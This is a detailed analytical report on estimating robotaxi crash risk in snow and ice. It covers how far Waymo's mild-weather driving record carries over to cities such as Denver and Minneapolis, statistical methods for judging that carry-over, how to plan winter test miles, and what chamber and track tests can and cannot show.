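crash rate = situations that need a response per million miles × chance of a late response × chance that a late response ends in a crash

Suppose that on dry roads a car meets 2,000 such situations per million miles, responds late in 0.1% of them, and crashes in 30% of those cases. Its crash rate is 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.6 per million miles. In snow, traffic is thinner and the car meets 1,500 situations per million miles, but it responds late in 0.3% of them and crashes in 60% of those cases. Its crash rate is then 2.7 per million miles, or 4.5 times as high. If the car slows down enough that only 30% of its late responses end in a crash, the rate drops to 1.35.

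These numbers are invented, but a company can measure the first two on supervised drives and estimate the third from stopping distances. It should add crashes that begin with a slide separately, because a car can lose its grip on an empty road even if its sensors miss nothing.

### Failures with a shared cause

The case for using several sensors rests on their failing at different times. Suppose cameras, lidar and radar each miss a hazard 1% of the time, independently. All three miss it once in a million times. Now suppose that in freezing rain ice covers all three sensors 0.5% of the time. The chance that all three miss is:

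0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01³ = 0.005001

That is about one in 200, or 5,000 times as high as before. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause, and making each sensor twice as good in clear air would barely reduce it.

In winter, a shared cause can realistically make several sensors fail at once. Physics Today noted that snow and ice can quickly build up on cameras, lidar and radar alike. The cars in the federal tests had both cameras and radar, but having both did not prevent any of them from failing when ice covered the sensors. Heaters, wipers and washers reduce the risk, but they can introduce another shared cause if one pump or one tank of washer fluid serves every sensor. Software can also be a shared cause. If the camera and lidar models were both trained on data with no snow-covered cyclists, both may miss the same cyclist even when the sensors are clean.

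The same weather can defeat several layers of protection at once, which makes averages misleading. In the example above, the car responded late in 0.3% of situations in snow and crashed in 60% of those cases. Suppose half of those situations occur in light snow, where the figures are 0.1% and 30%, and the other half on ice, where they are 0.5% and 90%. The averages are still 0.3% and 60%, but the crash rate is now:

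1,500 × (0.001 × 0.3 + 0.005 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 3.6 per million miles

Multiplying the averages gave 2.7, which is a quarter too low, because the car responds late most often in the conditions where it is least able to stop. An assessor should calculate the rate for each condition before combining the results.

Bad weather can make a vehicle's sensors fail together without causing a crash. In 2019, Denver's transit agency tested a driverless shuttle whose sensors malfunctioned in snow and heavy rain, which disrupted service, according to Physics Today. A slow shuttle on a fixed route can simply stop, but a robotaxi that loses all its sensors at 30 mph on packed snow will travel another 46 metres after it starts to brake, with no sensor data about the road ahead.

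## Deciding how much of a mild-weather record carries over to a harsher place

Some of the ways a robotaxi can fail in Minneapolis have nothing to do with snow. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are good evidence about those failures, so an assessor has reason to count them. But giving every mile full weight would mean assuming that snow makes no difference.

### The case for carrying the record over

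Waymo uses one driving system, the Waymo Driver, in every city. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) says the company compares the system's performance in each new city with a proven baseline and refines the software where local conditions require it. The paper also says these local differences are "becoming fewer with every city". Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told Fast Company (2025) that Los Angeles had gone faster than Phoenix and San Francisco, Austin faster than Los Angeles, and Atlanta faster still.

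Many causes of crashes also have little to do with the weather. Waymo designed its system to avoid speeding, impairment and distraction, and a computer doesn't get drunk or look at a phone in any season. Of the roughly 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. According to Streetsblog USA (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. The other driver therefore probably ran into the Waymo car in most of the 88 collisions.

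The best argument for carry-over is how little the injury-crash rate changes from city to city.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 |

The highest human rate is 3.4 times the lowest, but Waymo's highest is only 1.7 times its lowest. Even if Waymo's true rate were identical in all five places, chance would produce differences this large nearly 20% of the time. San Francisco has steep hills and dense traffic, and Phoenix has wide roads on a grid, so the system's safety seems to depend little on street layout. One could reasonably expect a similar rate in Minneapolis in July.

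Waymo's results vary more between cities for minor crashes. For the police-reportable crashes in the Institute's study, Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the rate in Austin was 4% above the human rate, though on a small sample. Streetsblog USA cautions that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes people report.

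### Why the five cities' agreement is not evidence about snow

Suppose one engineer believes that snow leaves the cars' injury-crash rate at 0.67 per million miles, and another believes that snow multiplies it by 100. Both would predict the same rates for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because those cities get almost no snow. Results from these five cities therefore give no reason to prefer either belief, and adding results from Miami, Houston and Orlando would not help.

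A low average crash rate doesn't rule out problems in particular weather. Austin has the lowest injury-crash rate of the five areas, but CBS News reported that it was among the cities where Waymo's cars had trouble avoiding flooded streets in May 2026.

Driving skills do not always carry over to a new place, even when the weather stays the same. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a research system to imitate drivers in Boston, then tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. It reached its destination in 42% of the nine-second test scenarios. After practising in a simulator built from Singapore's map, it succeeded in more than 90%. A commercial robotaxi should perform much better from the start, but the experiment shows that a system can need practice in a new place before it drives well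 there.

Waymo (2023) credited its rain testing in Miami with enabling it to carry passengers in wet weather in California and Phoenix. The evidence carried over to other places, but it came from driving in the same kind of weather. By the same reasoning, supervised miles in Michigan snow are better evidence about driving in Denver in January than driverless miles in Phoenix are.

Waymo told a Denver television station that its cars had driven through routine snowstorms in Minneapolis and that what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet (Fish, *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, 2026). Training the whole fleet on data from Minneapolis could well make the Denver cars safer, but Waymo would still need results from driving in snow to show that it has. Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, told KUNC "we'll see" when asked whether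 the cars would be safer than human drivers in Denver's bad weather (*Waymo has arrived in Denver*, 2026).

### Credibility weighting

Insurers face a similar problem when they set prices for a town with few past claims. Their usual solution, credibility weighting, combines the town's own record with the average for all towns:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Here w is the number of miles driven in the town, and K is the number of miles at which the town's own rate and the average get equal weight. K is the typical variance within a town divided by the variance between towns, so it is larger when each town's record is noisier and smaller when the towns' true rates differ more.

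Suppose robotaxis average 0.7 injury crashes per million miles across all cities, and K is 15 million miles. If a city has 5 million miles and a rate of 1.2, its own rate gets a weight of 5 ÷ (5 + 15), or 0.25. The city's estimated rate is then (0.25 × 1.2) + (0.75 × 0.7), or 0.83. After 45 million miles at the same rate, the weight would be 0.75 and the estimate 1.08.

A city with no miles gets a weight of zero, so its estimate is the average, 0.7. That is sensible if the new city resembles the old ones, but the formula also gives 0.7 for a new, snowy city because it doesn't account for weather.

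Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied the method to 648 Waymo crashes between June 2025 and April 2026. Jang estimated from Waymo's published totals that the cars drove 116 million miles in that time.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Weight Z | Combined estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
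| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These rates are much higher than the injury rates because they include every crash Waymo had to report to the federal regulator, however minor. In about 41% of the crashes it reports, the collision changes the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

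The weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, which is large for cities with dozens or hundreds of crashes each. If each city's crashes had varied only as much as the Poisson distribution predicts, K would have been below 1 million miles and every weight above 0.9. Jang measured how much each city's rate varied between quarters and software releases, and found far more variation than the Poisson distribution predicts. Some of this variation may be artificial, because Waymo does not publish its miles by release.

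Jang's K is unsuitable for snow because it reflects how much crash rates differ between four cities without snow. Suppose a fleet drives 200,000 miles in snow and has ten crashes, or 50 per million miles. If snow were treated as another city, it would get a weight of 0.2 ÷ 56.2, or 0.4%, and the estimate would rise only from the four-city average of 5.59 crashes per million miles to 5.75. A suitable K would have to reflect how much crash rates differ between kinds of weather, which can't be estimated from Jang's data.

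### Jang's predictions for Miami, Boston and Denver

Jang also built a model that gives more weight to cities resembling the new one. It measures this resemblance with a neural network trained on 5,239 map cells, each about 460 metres across. The network's inputs are road layout, population and commuting habits, land use, and fatal crashes involving human drivers. Jang used the model to predict crash rates in three cities before Waymo had any record there.

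| City | Most similar city (similarity, out of 1) | Median prediction, crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miami | San Francisco (0.80) | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco (0.87) | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin (0.76) | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

Denver has the narrowest interval and so looks the most predictable of the three, because its roads and population resemble those of Austin and Phoenix. The model has no separate factor for snow. Fatal crashes on snowy roads count towards the similarity measure, but only together with all other fatal crashes.

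The model includes weather directly, using the shares of operating hours with rain and with fog. Data from only four cities were not enough to establish an effect for either. The estimated effect of rain was 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.41, and the effect of fog was −0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.43.

All three medians are also implausibly low. The lowest rate in any of the four original cities was 2.90, and Austin's rate of 10.15 is far outside the interval for Denver. This is probably because the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software release. For the release involved in about 99% of the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by about 6. Including it would raise the median for Denver to about 6.0, close to the four-city average.

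Jang tested the model by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. The predictions were much better when the model allowed cities to have different crash rates than when it treated them all as one. Adding the similarity measure did not improve them further. In Jang's simulations, about twelve cities were needed for an 80% chance of detecting the similarity measure's advantage over a simpler measure. Waymo now serves more cities than that, but data from a dozen cities without snow could not show whether the measure works for snow.

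The model can update its prediction as a new city gathers miles. If Denver's first million miles were crash-free, the predicted median would fall from 0.98 to 0.65. Waymo opened there in September, so many of those miles could be driven on dry autumn streets, yet they would also lower the prediction for January. An insurer setting one price for the whole year might accept that, but a city deciding whether to allow service in snow should not rely on the lower prediction.

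### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible crash rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. When crashes are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete one. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and colleagues have developed a conservative version in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the crash rate is below some goal. The method uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable result.

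Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used it to work out what happens when a company moves its cars from City A to City B. The assessor starts with two beliefs:

1. With confidence θ, the death rate in City A meets the company's goal, ε. In the example, θ is 90% and the goal is a hundredth of the human death rate.
2. With confidence φ, the death rate in City B is no worse than in City A.

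The company wants to show with 95% confidence that the death rate in City B is no higher than the human rate, p. After n_A miles in City A and n_B miles in City B without a death, the confidence is very nearly:

confidence = G ÷ (G + H + J)

G = (φ + θ − 1) × e^(−ε(n_A + n_B))

H = (1 − θ) × e^(−p(n_A + n_B))

J = (1 − φ) × e^(−p × n_B)

G is the possibility that the cars meet the safety goal in both cities, H that they fall just short of it in both, and J that they are almost perfect in City A but not safe enough in City B. Miles in City A reduce H but leave J unchanged, because we would expect a perfect record there if J were true.

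Under the first belief, 69 million miles without a death are enough for City A. How many miles City B then needs depends on φ. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 100%, 99% and 80%, and the other rows follow from their formula.

| Confidence that City B is no worse (φ) | Further miles needed in City B without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | about 70 million |
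| 80% | about 170 million |
| 50% | about 300 million |
| 10% or less | No number is enough |

A 1% doubt that the mild-weather record carries over to City B adds 19 million miles to the testing needed there. At 50% doubt, the testing needed exceeds the 275 million miles that RAND calculated without using any earlier evidence.

The last row applies to a move from Phoenix to Minneapolis in winter, since hardly anyone would put the chance that snow is no worse than Phoenix weather above 10%. In that row, the assessor is 90% confident that the cars meet the goal in City A but only 10% confident that City B is no worse. City B might be no worse only in the 10% of cases where the cars miss the goal in City A, so the two beliefs together don't support the claim that the cars are safe in City B. The assessor needs a separate argument about snow, such as one based on tests in snow.

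More driving in City A can even increase the number of miles required in City B. With φ at 80%, ten billion miles in City A without a death would raise the requirement for City B from about 170 million miles to about 260 million. A record that good suggests that the cars are nearly perfect in City A, which makes it harder for them to do at least as well in City B.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a move to easier conditions, from winter to summer in one city. They assumed that adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and used this difference to justify 90% confidence that summer is no worse. Even then, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. For a move from summer to winter, the same comparison would not support the belief that the new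 conditions are no worse, because adverse scenarios make up a larger share of winter driving.

### Replacing "no worse" with a limit on how much worse

An assessor who expects more injury crashes in snow can still use the mild-weather record by setting a limit on how much snow could raise the rate. The upper limit on Waymo's injury-crash rate in mild weather is 0.76 per million miles. If snow multiplies the rate by at most 3, the upper limit in snow is 2.3 per million miles. It rises to 6.8 if the multiplier is at most 9, and to 10.6 if it is at most 14.

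In the Minneapolis example, the human benchmark for snow was 7.1 injury crashes per million miles. The carry-over argument therefore works if the assessor can show that snow multiplies the cars' crash rate by no more than about 9. If the assessor has 95% confidence in the mild-weather limit and 95% in the multiplier, they have at least 90% confidence in the result.

The factor by which harsh weather raises human drivers' crash rate can't be assumed to apply to robotaxis, because people and robotaxis fail in different ways. Measurements of how weather affects detection and braking give a better estimate, but they miss failures that nobody has thought to measure.

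A company can also introduce the service in stages, which limits the harm if its estimate is wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping", according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). The company starts with little driving, and each stretch without a failure supports a somewhat longer one. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports Bishop and colleagues' argument that some practice like this is inevitable, because any safety claim made before deployment has a real chance of being wrong.

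For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the cars have no fault that would make them slide into a crash in light snow. Before any driving in snow, the chance that they complete the first 10,000 miles without such a crash is at least 90%. If they do, then even under the least favourable prior, the chance of avoiding such a crash is at least 99.6% over the next 1,000 miles and at least 97% over the next 10,000. These figures apply only to similar snow, so the company would have to start again with a small fleet when it moved on to heavier snow or ice.

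### Judging carry-over one cause at a time

A single multiplier for snow combines failures that snow barely affects with others that happen only in snow. Waymo (2022) similarly says that driving in varied settings shows which parts of its evaluation apply everywhere and which depend on the context. An assessor can decide for each cause of failure whether the new weather leaves it unchanged, worsens it or creates it. Before the winter starts, the assessor needs to write down a reason for each judgement and an observation that would refute it.

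| Cause of failure | Effect of snow and ice | Reason | Observation that would refute the judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car's computer restarts during a trip | Unchanged | The computer stays at a controlled temperature | More restarts per 1,000 hours below freezing than above |
| The car drives past barriers into a closed street | Unchanged | Barriers stand well above the snow | The car fails to detect a snow-covered barrier |
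| A driver behind runs into the car | Worsened, by up to 3 times | Braking distances are longer | Near-misses from behind are more than 3 times as frequent per mile |
| The car detects a pedestrian too late | Worsened, by up to 3 times | Falling snow hides people | Late detections are more than 3 times as frequent on the same streets |
| The car slides through a junction on ice | Created | The mild-weather record contains no ice | The record turns out to include similar slides, for example on wet leaves |
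| Ice covers several sensors at once | Created | The record contains no icing | The record turns out to include similar blockages, for example from mud |

The second row has a real example. KUNC reported in September that a Waymo car had driven past barricades into a Denver farmers market, without injuring anyone. This kind of failure can happen in any weather, so experience from other cities is relevant to it.

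The assessor should be slow to assume that harsher weather leaves a cause of crashes unchanged. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and weather can affect them even when they seem unrelated to Waymo's system, because the other driver is often the one who fails to stop and needs much more room to do so on packed snow. A failure can also have worse consequences without becoming more frequent. For example, a computer restart that leads to a gentle stop on a dry road could leave the car sliding on ice.

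Grouping crashes by how weather affects their causes makes it possible to adjust the mild-weather rate for a harsher place. Suppose that 0.20 of Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles come from causes that snow doesn't affect, and the other 0.47 come from causes that snow makes three times as frequent. The rate in snow would then be 0.20 + (3 × 0.47), or about 1.6 injury crashes per million miles.

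The mild-weather record contains no evidence about crash causes that snow creates. If the fleet has driven 200,000 miles in snow without a crash, the upper limit on crashes from those causes is 15 per million miles. Adding the mild-weather record's limit of 1.6 for other causes brings the total to 16.6. But the snow miles alone already give an upper limit of 15 for all causes together, so the mild-weather record adds nothing at this stage. It becomes useful once other tests lower the limit for the causes that snow creates. If closed-track tests and simulation could justify a limit of 2 per million miles for those causes, the total would be 3.6, about half the human benchmark of 7.1.

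If an observation refutes a judgement, the assessor should change the category or the multiplier and recalculate, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, Waymo issued a software update in May to fix the problem behind its flooding recall, but another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta later that month, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Anyone who had judged the problem solved by the update then had reason to withdraw that judgement.

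## Choosing places and seasons for road tests

A company that wants to carry passengers through a Minneapolis winter first has to test its vehicles on snow and ice with a trained person at the wheel. It can do this only when roads are snowy or icy, so it has to decide how many test miles to drive in each road condition and where it can drive them.

### Dividing a fixed number of test miles

A test mile is worth most in a condition that will make up a large share of the service, where failures do the most harm, and where the failure rate is most uncertain. If failures follow the Poisson distribution, the typical error in a measured rate is proportional to the square root of that rate. To estimate overall harm as precisely as possible, the company should divide its miles in proportion to:

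share of service × harm per failure × √(expected failure rate)

This is a version of Neyman allocation, which survey statisticians use to decide how many people to interview in each group.

Suppose the company can afford 100,000 supervised test miles in Minneapolis. Crashes are too rare to measure over that distance, so the company counts problems that force the operator to take over. The inputs in this table are invented.

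| Road | Share of service | Expected problems per 10,000 miles | Relative harm | Miles in proportion to local weather | Miles by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 75% | 1 | 1 | 75,000 | 37,000 |
| Wet | 12% | 4 | 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Snowy | 10% | 9 | 2 | 10,000 | 29,000 |
| Icy | 3% | 25 | 3 | 3,000 | 22,000 |

If the company drove in whatever weather came, it would expect only seven or eight problems on ice, compared with 55 if it used the formula. Using the formula would also cut the typical error in its estimate of overall harm from about 20% to 12%. The company would need to drive about 278,000 miles in whatever weather came to get the same accuracy.

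The company must then weight each condition's result by its share of service. The service would have only 2.9 problems per 10,000 miles, but dividing all the test problems by all the test miles would give 9.0, because so much of the testing is on ice.

The table is also calculated as if the company had no earlier record. Waymo already has a great deal of evidence about dry roads, and probably about wet ones. It might keep 10,000 miles for each of those, to check the local streets, and use the formula to divide the other 80,000 into 46,000 miles on snow and 34,000 on ice.

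The expected problem rates are guesses, so the company should drive perhaps a fifth of the miles, update the rates and recalculate how to divide the rest. If the first icy miles produce no problems, it should use the upper limit of the rate for ice, which is safer than zero because a rate of zero would make the formula assign no more miles to ice.

A shortage of icy roads may limit testing before the budget does. A dozen cars averaging 15 mph need 189 hours to cover 34,000 miles on ice. If Minneapolis streets are icy 3% of the time, that is about 263 hours a year, many of them at night. The cars would have to be out for almost three-quarters of all icy hours to finish in one year, so a company in a hurry has to test in other icy cities too.

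### Waymo's search for snow

Waymo has tested in cold weather since 2012, according to Waymo (2017), and it chose Michigan for its winter testing in 2017. Waymo wrote that by October 2025 it had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, and that it regularly drove in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.

A crash-free record over 20,000 snowy miles would give an upper limit of 150 injury crashes per million miles, and one over 99,000 miles would give a limit of 30. These limits are generous to the vehicle because an operator can prevent crashes and the total mixes light dustings with much worse conditions. The miles are more useful for training the software and finding common faults. At a hypothetical rate of 9 problems per 10,000 snowy miles, 50,000 miles would reveal about 45.

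Truckee, a small mountain town in the Sierra where Waymo tested, has plenty of snow, which makes it a sensible place for early work. Engineers can learn there how tyres behave on packed snow, but they can learn much less about driving among buses, cyclists and rows of parked cars between snowbanks.

In the winter of 2025–26, Waymo moved more of this work into large cities. It began driving in Minneapolis on 20 November, as it announced in *From the road* (2025). In March 2026, it released footage of its cars in wintry conditions in Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington.

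An assessor should ask whether a person or the ADS was driving. Hunt (2026) reported that people drove the cars in Philadelphia from the summer, and that supervised tests of the ADS began in December. Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025) reported that the cars in Denver were still mapping streets in early December, and that Waymo had no date for supervised tests. Miles that a person drives through snow produce sensor data for training, but they do not show how the ADS would have driven.

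### Denver's dry winter

A dozen Waymo cars spent five months on Denver's streets and encountered hardly any winter weather. The company's first winter there was the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century, Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* reported in March 2026. Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, which had been Waymo's coldest city with driverless service, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

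Waymo says its whole fleet learns from each vehicle. Its spokesperson Sandy Karp defended that claim to Westword, saying the season had brought heavy lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast, so the system already had experience of such weather elsewhere. But Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive in 2025 that Waymo needed "four seasons of data in the Northeast" before carrying paying riders there.

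Waymo is probably right about the parts of winter driving that are the same everywhere. Packed snow at a given temperature gives tyres about the same grip in Minneapolis as in Denver, and software that has learned to ignore falling snow in Detroit should also ignore it in Colorado.

Bauchwitz's argument is stronger for conditions that differ between cities. Tests in Detroit, for example, cannot show which streets Denver ploughs last. Waymo told Hunt that it was learning "how each city responds to snow", including road maintenance and closures. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that self-driving cars struggle with inconsistent ploughing and partly covered roads.

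Testing in all four seasons does not ensure enough driving in snow. Waymo's cars arrived in Denver in September 2025 and began carrying the public a year later, so they had been there for all four seasons but had driven little in snow. A requirement for a minimum number of separate snowfalls and miles driven in snow would have revealed this shortfall.

A company needs to test its cars in 29 independent snowfalls without a serious failure to be 95% confident that they can handle more than nine snowfalls in ten. That could take more than one winter in a single city. Testing in several cities at once is faster and protects against a winter with little snow in one of them. The cities should be far apart, because tests in Detroit and Buffalo during the same storm are not fully independent.

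Waymo's claim about fleet learning is also easy to test. Suppose the current software release has 9 problems per 10,000 snowy miles in Minneapolis. If the learning carries over fully, the first 3,000 snowy miles in Denver should produce about 2.7 problems. Seven or more problems would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so that many would suggest that the software needs more work for Denver's snow or streets.

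### What winter shuttle pilots have found

Minnesota has published more detail about automated driving in winter than the robotaxi companies have. In an early trial in 2017 and 2018, the state ran a small driverless bus at 2 to 11 mph at a test site. The bus slowed or stopped for falling snow, blowing snow and exhaust fumes, and snowbanks blocked its programmed route until crews removed them, according to the Minnesota Department of Transportation's *MnDOT Autonomous Bus Pilot* (2024).

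The goMARTI project then put automated vans on public roads in Grand Rapids, a town of about 11,000 people that averages more than 50 snow days a year. Minnesota Department of Transportation's *goMARTI* (2025) covers about 225,000 miles of driving from October 2022 to December 2024. The vans, from the Michigan company May Mobility, ran 50 hours a week and always had an operator behind the wheel. They had two minor collisions. A scooter rider hit one van from behind, and another vehicle rear-ended a van at a railway crossing.

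The vans drove themselves 30.5% of the time in January 2023 and 90.3% in January 2024. That comparison overstates the system's improvement, because the first January had 15 snow days and the second had nine. March and December 2023 are a fairer comparison, because they had 15 and 14 snow days and the temperature never fell below 0°F in either month. The share rose from 69.5% in March to 88.9% in December. Some of that rise probably had little to do with snow, since the share was only 71.6% in April, which had two snow days.

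The project also classified each day by how the service ran. These are the totals for January to March plus November and December.

| Winter months | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow days | 61 | 42 |
| Days with no service | 1 | 5 |
| Days with people doing all the driving | 5 | 5 |
| Days with partial service or partial automation | 59 | 15 |

Fully manual days fell from 24 to 7 over the whole year, which the department attributes to better software, operations and training. But 14 of the 24 were in May and June 2023, when a technical fault kept the vans in manual mode for more than two weeks. The number of fully manual days in the winter months did not change. The large improvement was in partial days, and it remains large after allowing for fewer snow days.

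Some of the gain came from choosing easier roads. The team reduced speeds on side roads in winter and favoured main roads, which the city ploughs first. This made the service more reliable for passengers, but the vans also spent less time on unploughed streets, so the later percentages are weaker evidence about performance there. The percentages also do not show how often operators took over, since one long manual stretch and fifty short ones can produce the same figure.

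The automated driving record includes no extreme cold, because the vans' lidar could not operate below 0°F and people drove at those temperatures. At −22°F the cameras also reached their limit, and the service closed for the day. May Mobility's vans in Eden Prairie, a suburb of Minneapolis, have the same 0°F limit. They drove themselves about 60% of the time in late 2025, but people did all the driving in the snowstorm of 9 December, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026). A shuttle company could truthfully say that its vans had operated through that storm, even though the ADS did none of the driving.

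### Two robotaxi designs in Detroit

Detroit now offers a chance to compare two robotaxi designs in the same winter. Tesla's Cybercabs, which rely on cameras alone, joined Waymo's cars on the area's roads in autumn 2026, according to WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit's Robotaxi Race* (2026). Waymo's cars also use radar and lidar. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) explains that Tesla is betting a camera-only system will make large fleets cheaper.

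Experts disagree about which design will do better in snow. Bauchwitz told Smart Cities Dive that a car with several kinds of sensor will generally have at least one that works in any given weather. Eran Ofir, who runs the self-driving software company Imagry, was more confident in Tesla. He argued that winter storms can cause trouble for cars that rely on maps, while Tesla's software takes cues from everything around it. Imagry also builds mapless systems, so Ofir has a commercial interest in that view.

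If two companies' fleets drive the same streets during the same snowfalls, weather accounts for little of the difference between their results. The companies would still need to count problems in the same way and report supervised and driverless miles separately.

### Passing each stage separately in each condition

Waymo starts service in a new city in stages. People first drive the cars to map the streets, then supervise while the automated driving system drives. Next, the cars run with nobody at the wheel and carry only employees. Finally, the company invites the public, a few riders at a time.

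| Stage | Denver | Detroit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mapping and supervised tests | From September 2025 | From November 2025 |
| Driverless cars, employees only | From July 2026 | From October 2026 |
| Public rides | From 1 September 2026 | No date announced |

Each stage of testing can reveal problems that did not show up in the one before. During supervised tests, an operator can free a car from a snowbank or wipe a blocked sensor, so the company does not find out how often the car would have been stranded. Employee rides can show this while exposing few people to the risk. Members of the public may have needs that employees do not. Many of goMARTI's riders were elderly or had trouble walking, and in its first winter the team adjusted eight stops, many by only 10 to 20 feet, so that passengers would not have to cross snowbanks.

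The dates of the testing stages matter as much as their order. Chuang (2026) reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* that Waymo's Denver cars had been carrying employees for more than a month by late August. That stage took place in summer, so it provided no evidence about driverless cars in snow. Detroit's employee stage began in October, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities*, and could run through part of the winter. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid expects limited service there by the end of 2026 and a wider opening early in 2027, which would leave at most a few months of snow for employee rides.

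A company can avoid this problem by giving each condition its own stage. A fleet in Minneapolis might stand as follows in January:

| Condition | Current stage | Evidence needed for the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry and wet streets | Public rides | Already at the last stage |
| Light falling snow | Employee rides | Enough separate snowfalls without a crash or a stranded car |
| Packed snow | Supervised tests | A low enough rate of takeovers that prevented a crash |
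| Ice | Supervised tests | The same, plus evidence that the car slows before it loses grip |

When light snow begins, this fleet would stop taking public bookings and carry only employees. When the snow packs down or ice forms, the company would put operators back at the wheel. It needs a reliable way to tell which of these conditions the cars are driving in, and it must be able to get passengers out safely if the weather changes during a trip.

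Waymo already treats freeway driving separately from city driving. When it withdrew freeway rides in November 2026, it kept carrying passengers on city streets and continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, Kelety reported. Only freeway driving went back two stages, from public rides to supervised tests. A company could do the same with snow if the fault occurs only in snow. But a car that fails to recognise a barrier on a snowy street may also miss one on a dry street, in which case the company should reconsider driving in both conditions.

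Waymo has not made clear what service it offers Denver's passengers when it snows. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) does not mention snow, and The Next Web noted that the company did not say whether the cars would drive in it. In late November the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing in snow and winter conditions. The Ojai's improved sensor cleaning shows that Waymo intends to operate in snow, but does not commit the company to running the service then. The often-repeated claim that Waymo's cars come to a safe stop in a snowstorm dates from Waymo (2019), so it does not establish the Ojai's weather limits.

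If Waymo wants to carry the public through Denver's snow, it should first repeat the employee-rider stage there on snowy days. With dozens of cars in the city, it could gather several thousand driverless miles in one long snowfall, but it would still have tested the cars in only one snowfall.

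## Testing rare weather on closed tracks and in simulation

Waymo's first winter in Denver brought hardly any snow, and companies cannot control when freezing rain occurs. They can instead make artificial snow in a chamber, rent a frozen track or simulate a storm, but each method tests only part of the driving.

| Method | What it can settle | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow, rain or fog chamber | How well the sensors detect objects, and whether heaters and wipers keep them clear | Grip, traffic, long distances, hours of spray from other vehicles |
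| Low-grip track | How far the car needs to stop, and whether it recovers from a slide | City traffic, hidden patches of ice, narrow streets between snowbanks |
| Replayed drive | Whether new software decides better in a situation that a car has already met | Weather the fleet never recorded, and people's reactions to the new decision |
| Generated scene | Whether the software makes a dangerous decision in a situation that no car has met | Proof that real sensors, tyres and people would behave the same way |

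### Chambers and artificial rain

Waymo tests its hardware in a snow chamber. Engineers can make the snow in such a chamber drier or wetter by changing the air temperature, and can repeat the same snowfall after every change to a heater or wiper. The lidar on Minnesota's automated vans could not operate below 0°F, the kind of limit a cold chamber could reveal in an afternoon.

Most weather chambers are short. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes an indoor hall at CARISSMA, a German test centre, where artificial rain of 16 to 98 mm an hour falls on an area 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. The French fog chamber in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) can produce fog with small or large droplets, but it is only 30 metres long. A car travelling at 30 mph on packed snow has to detect a stationary object from 53 metres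 away to stop in time, and neither the rain area nor the fog chamber is that long.

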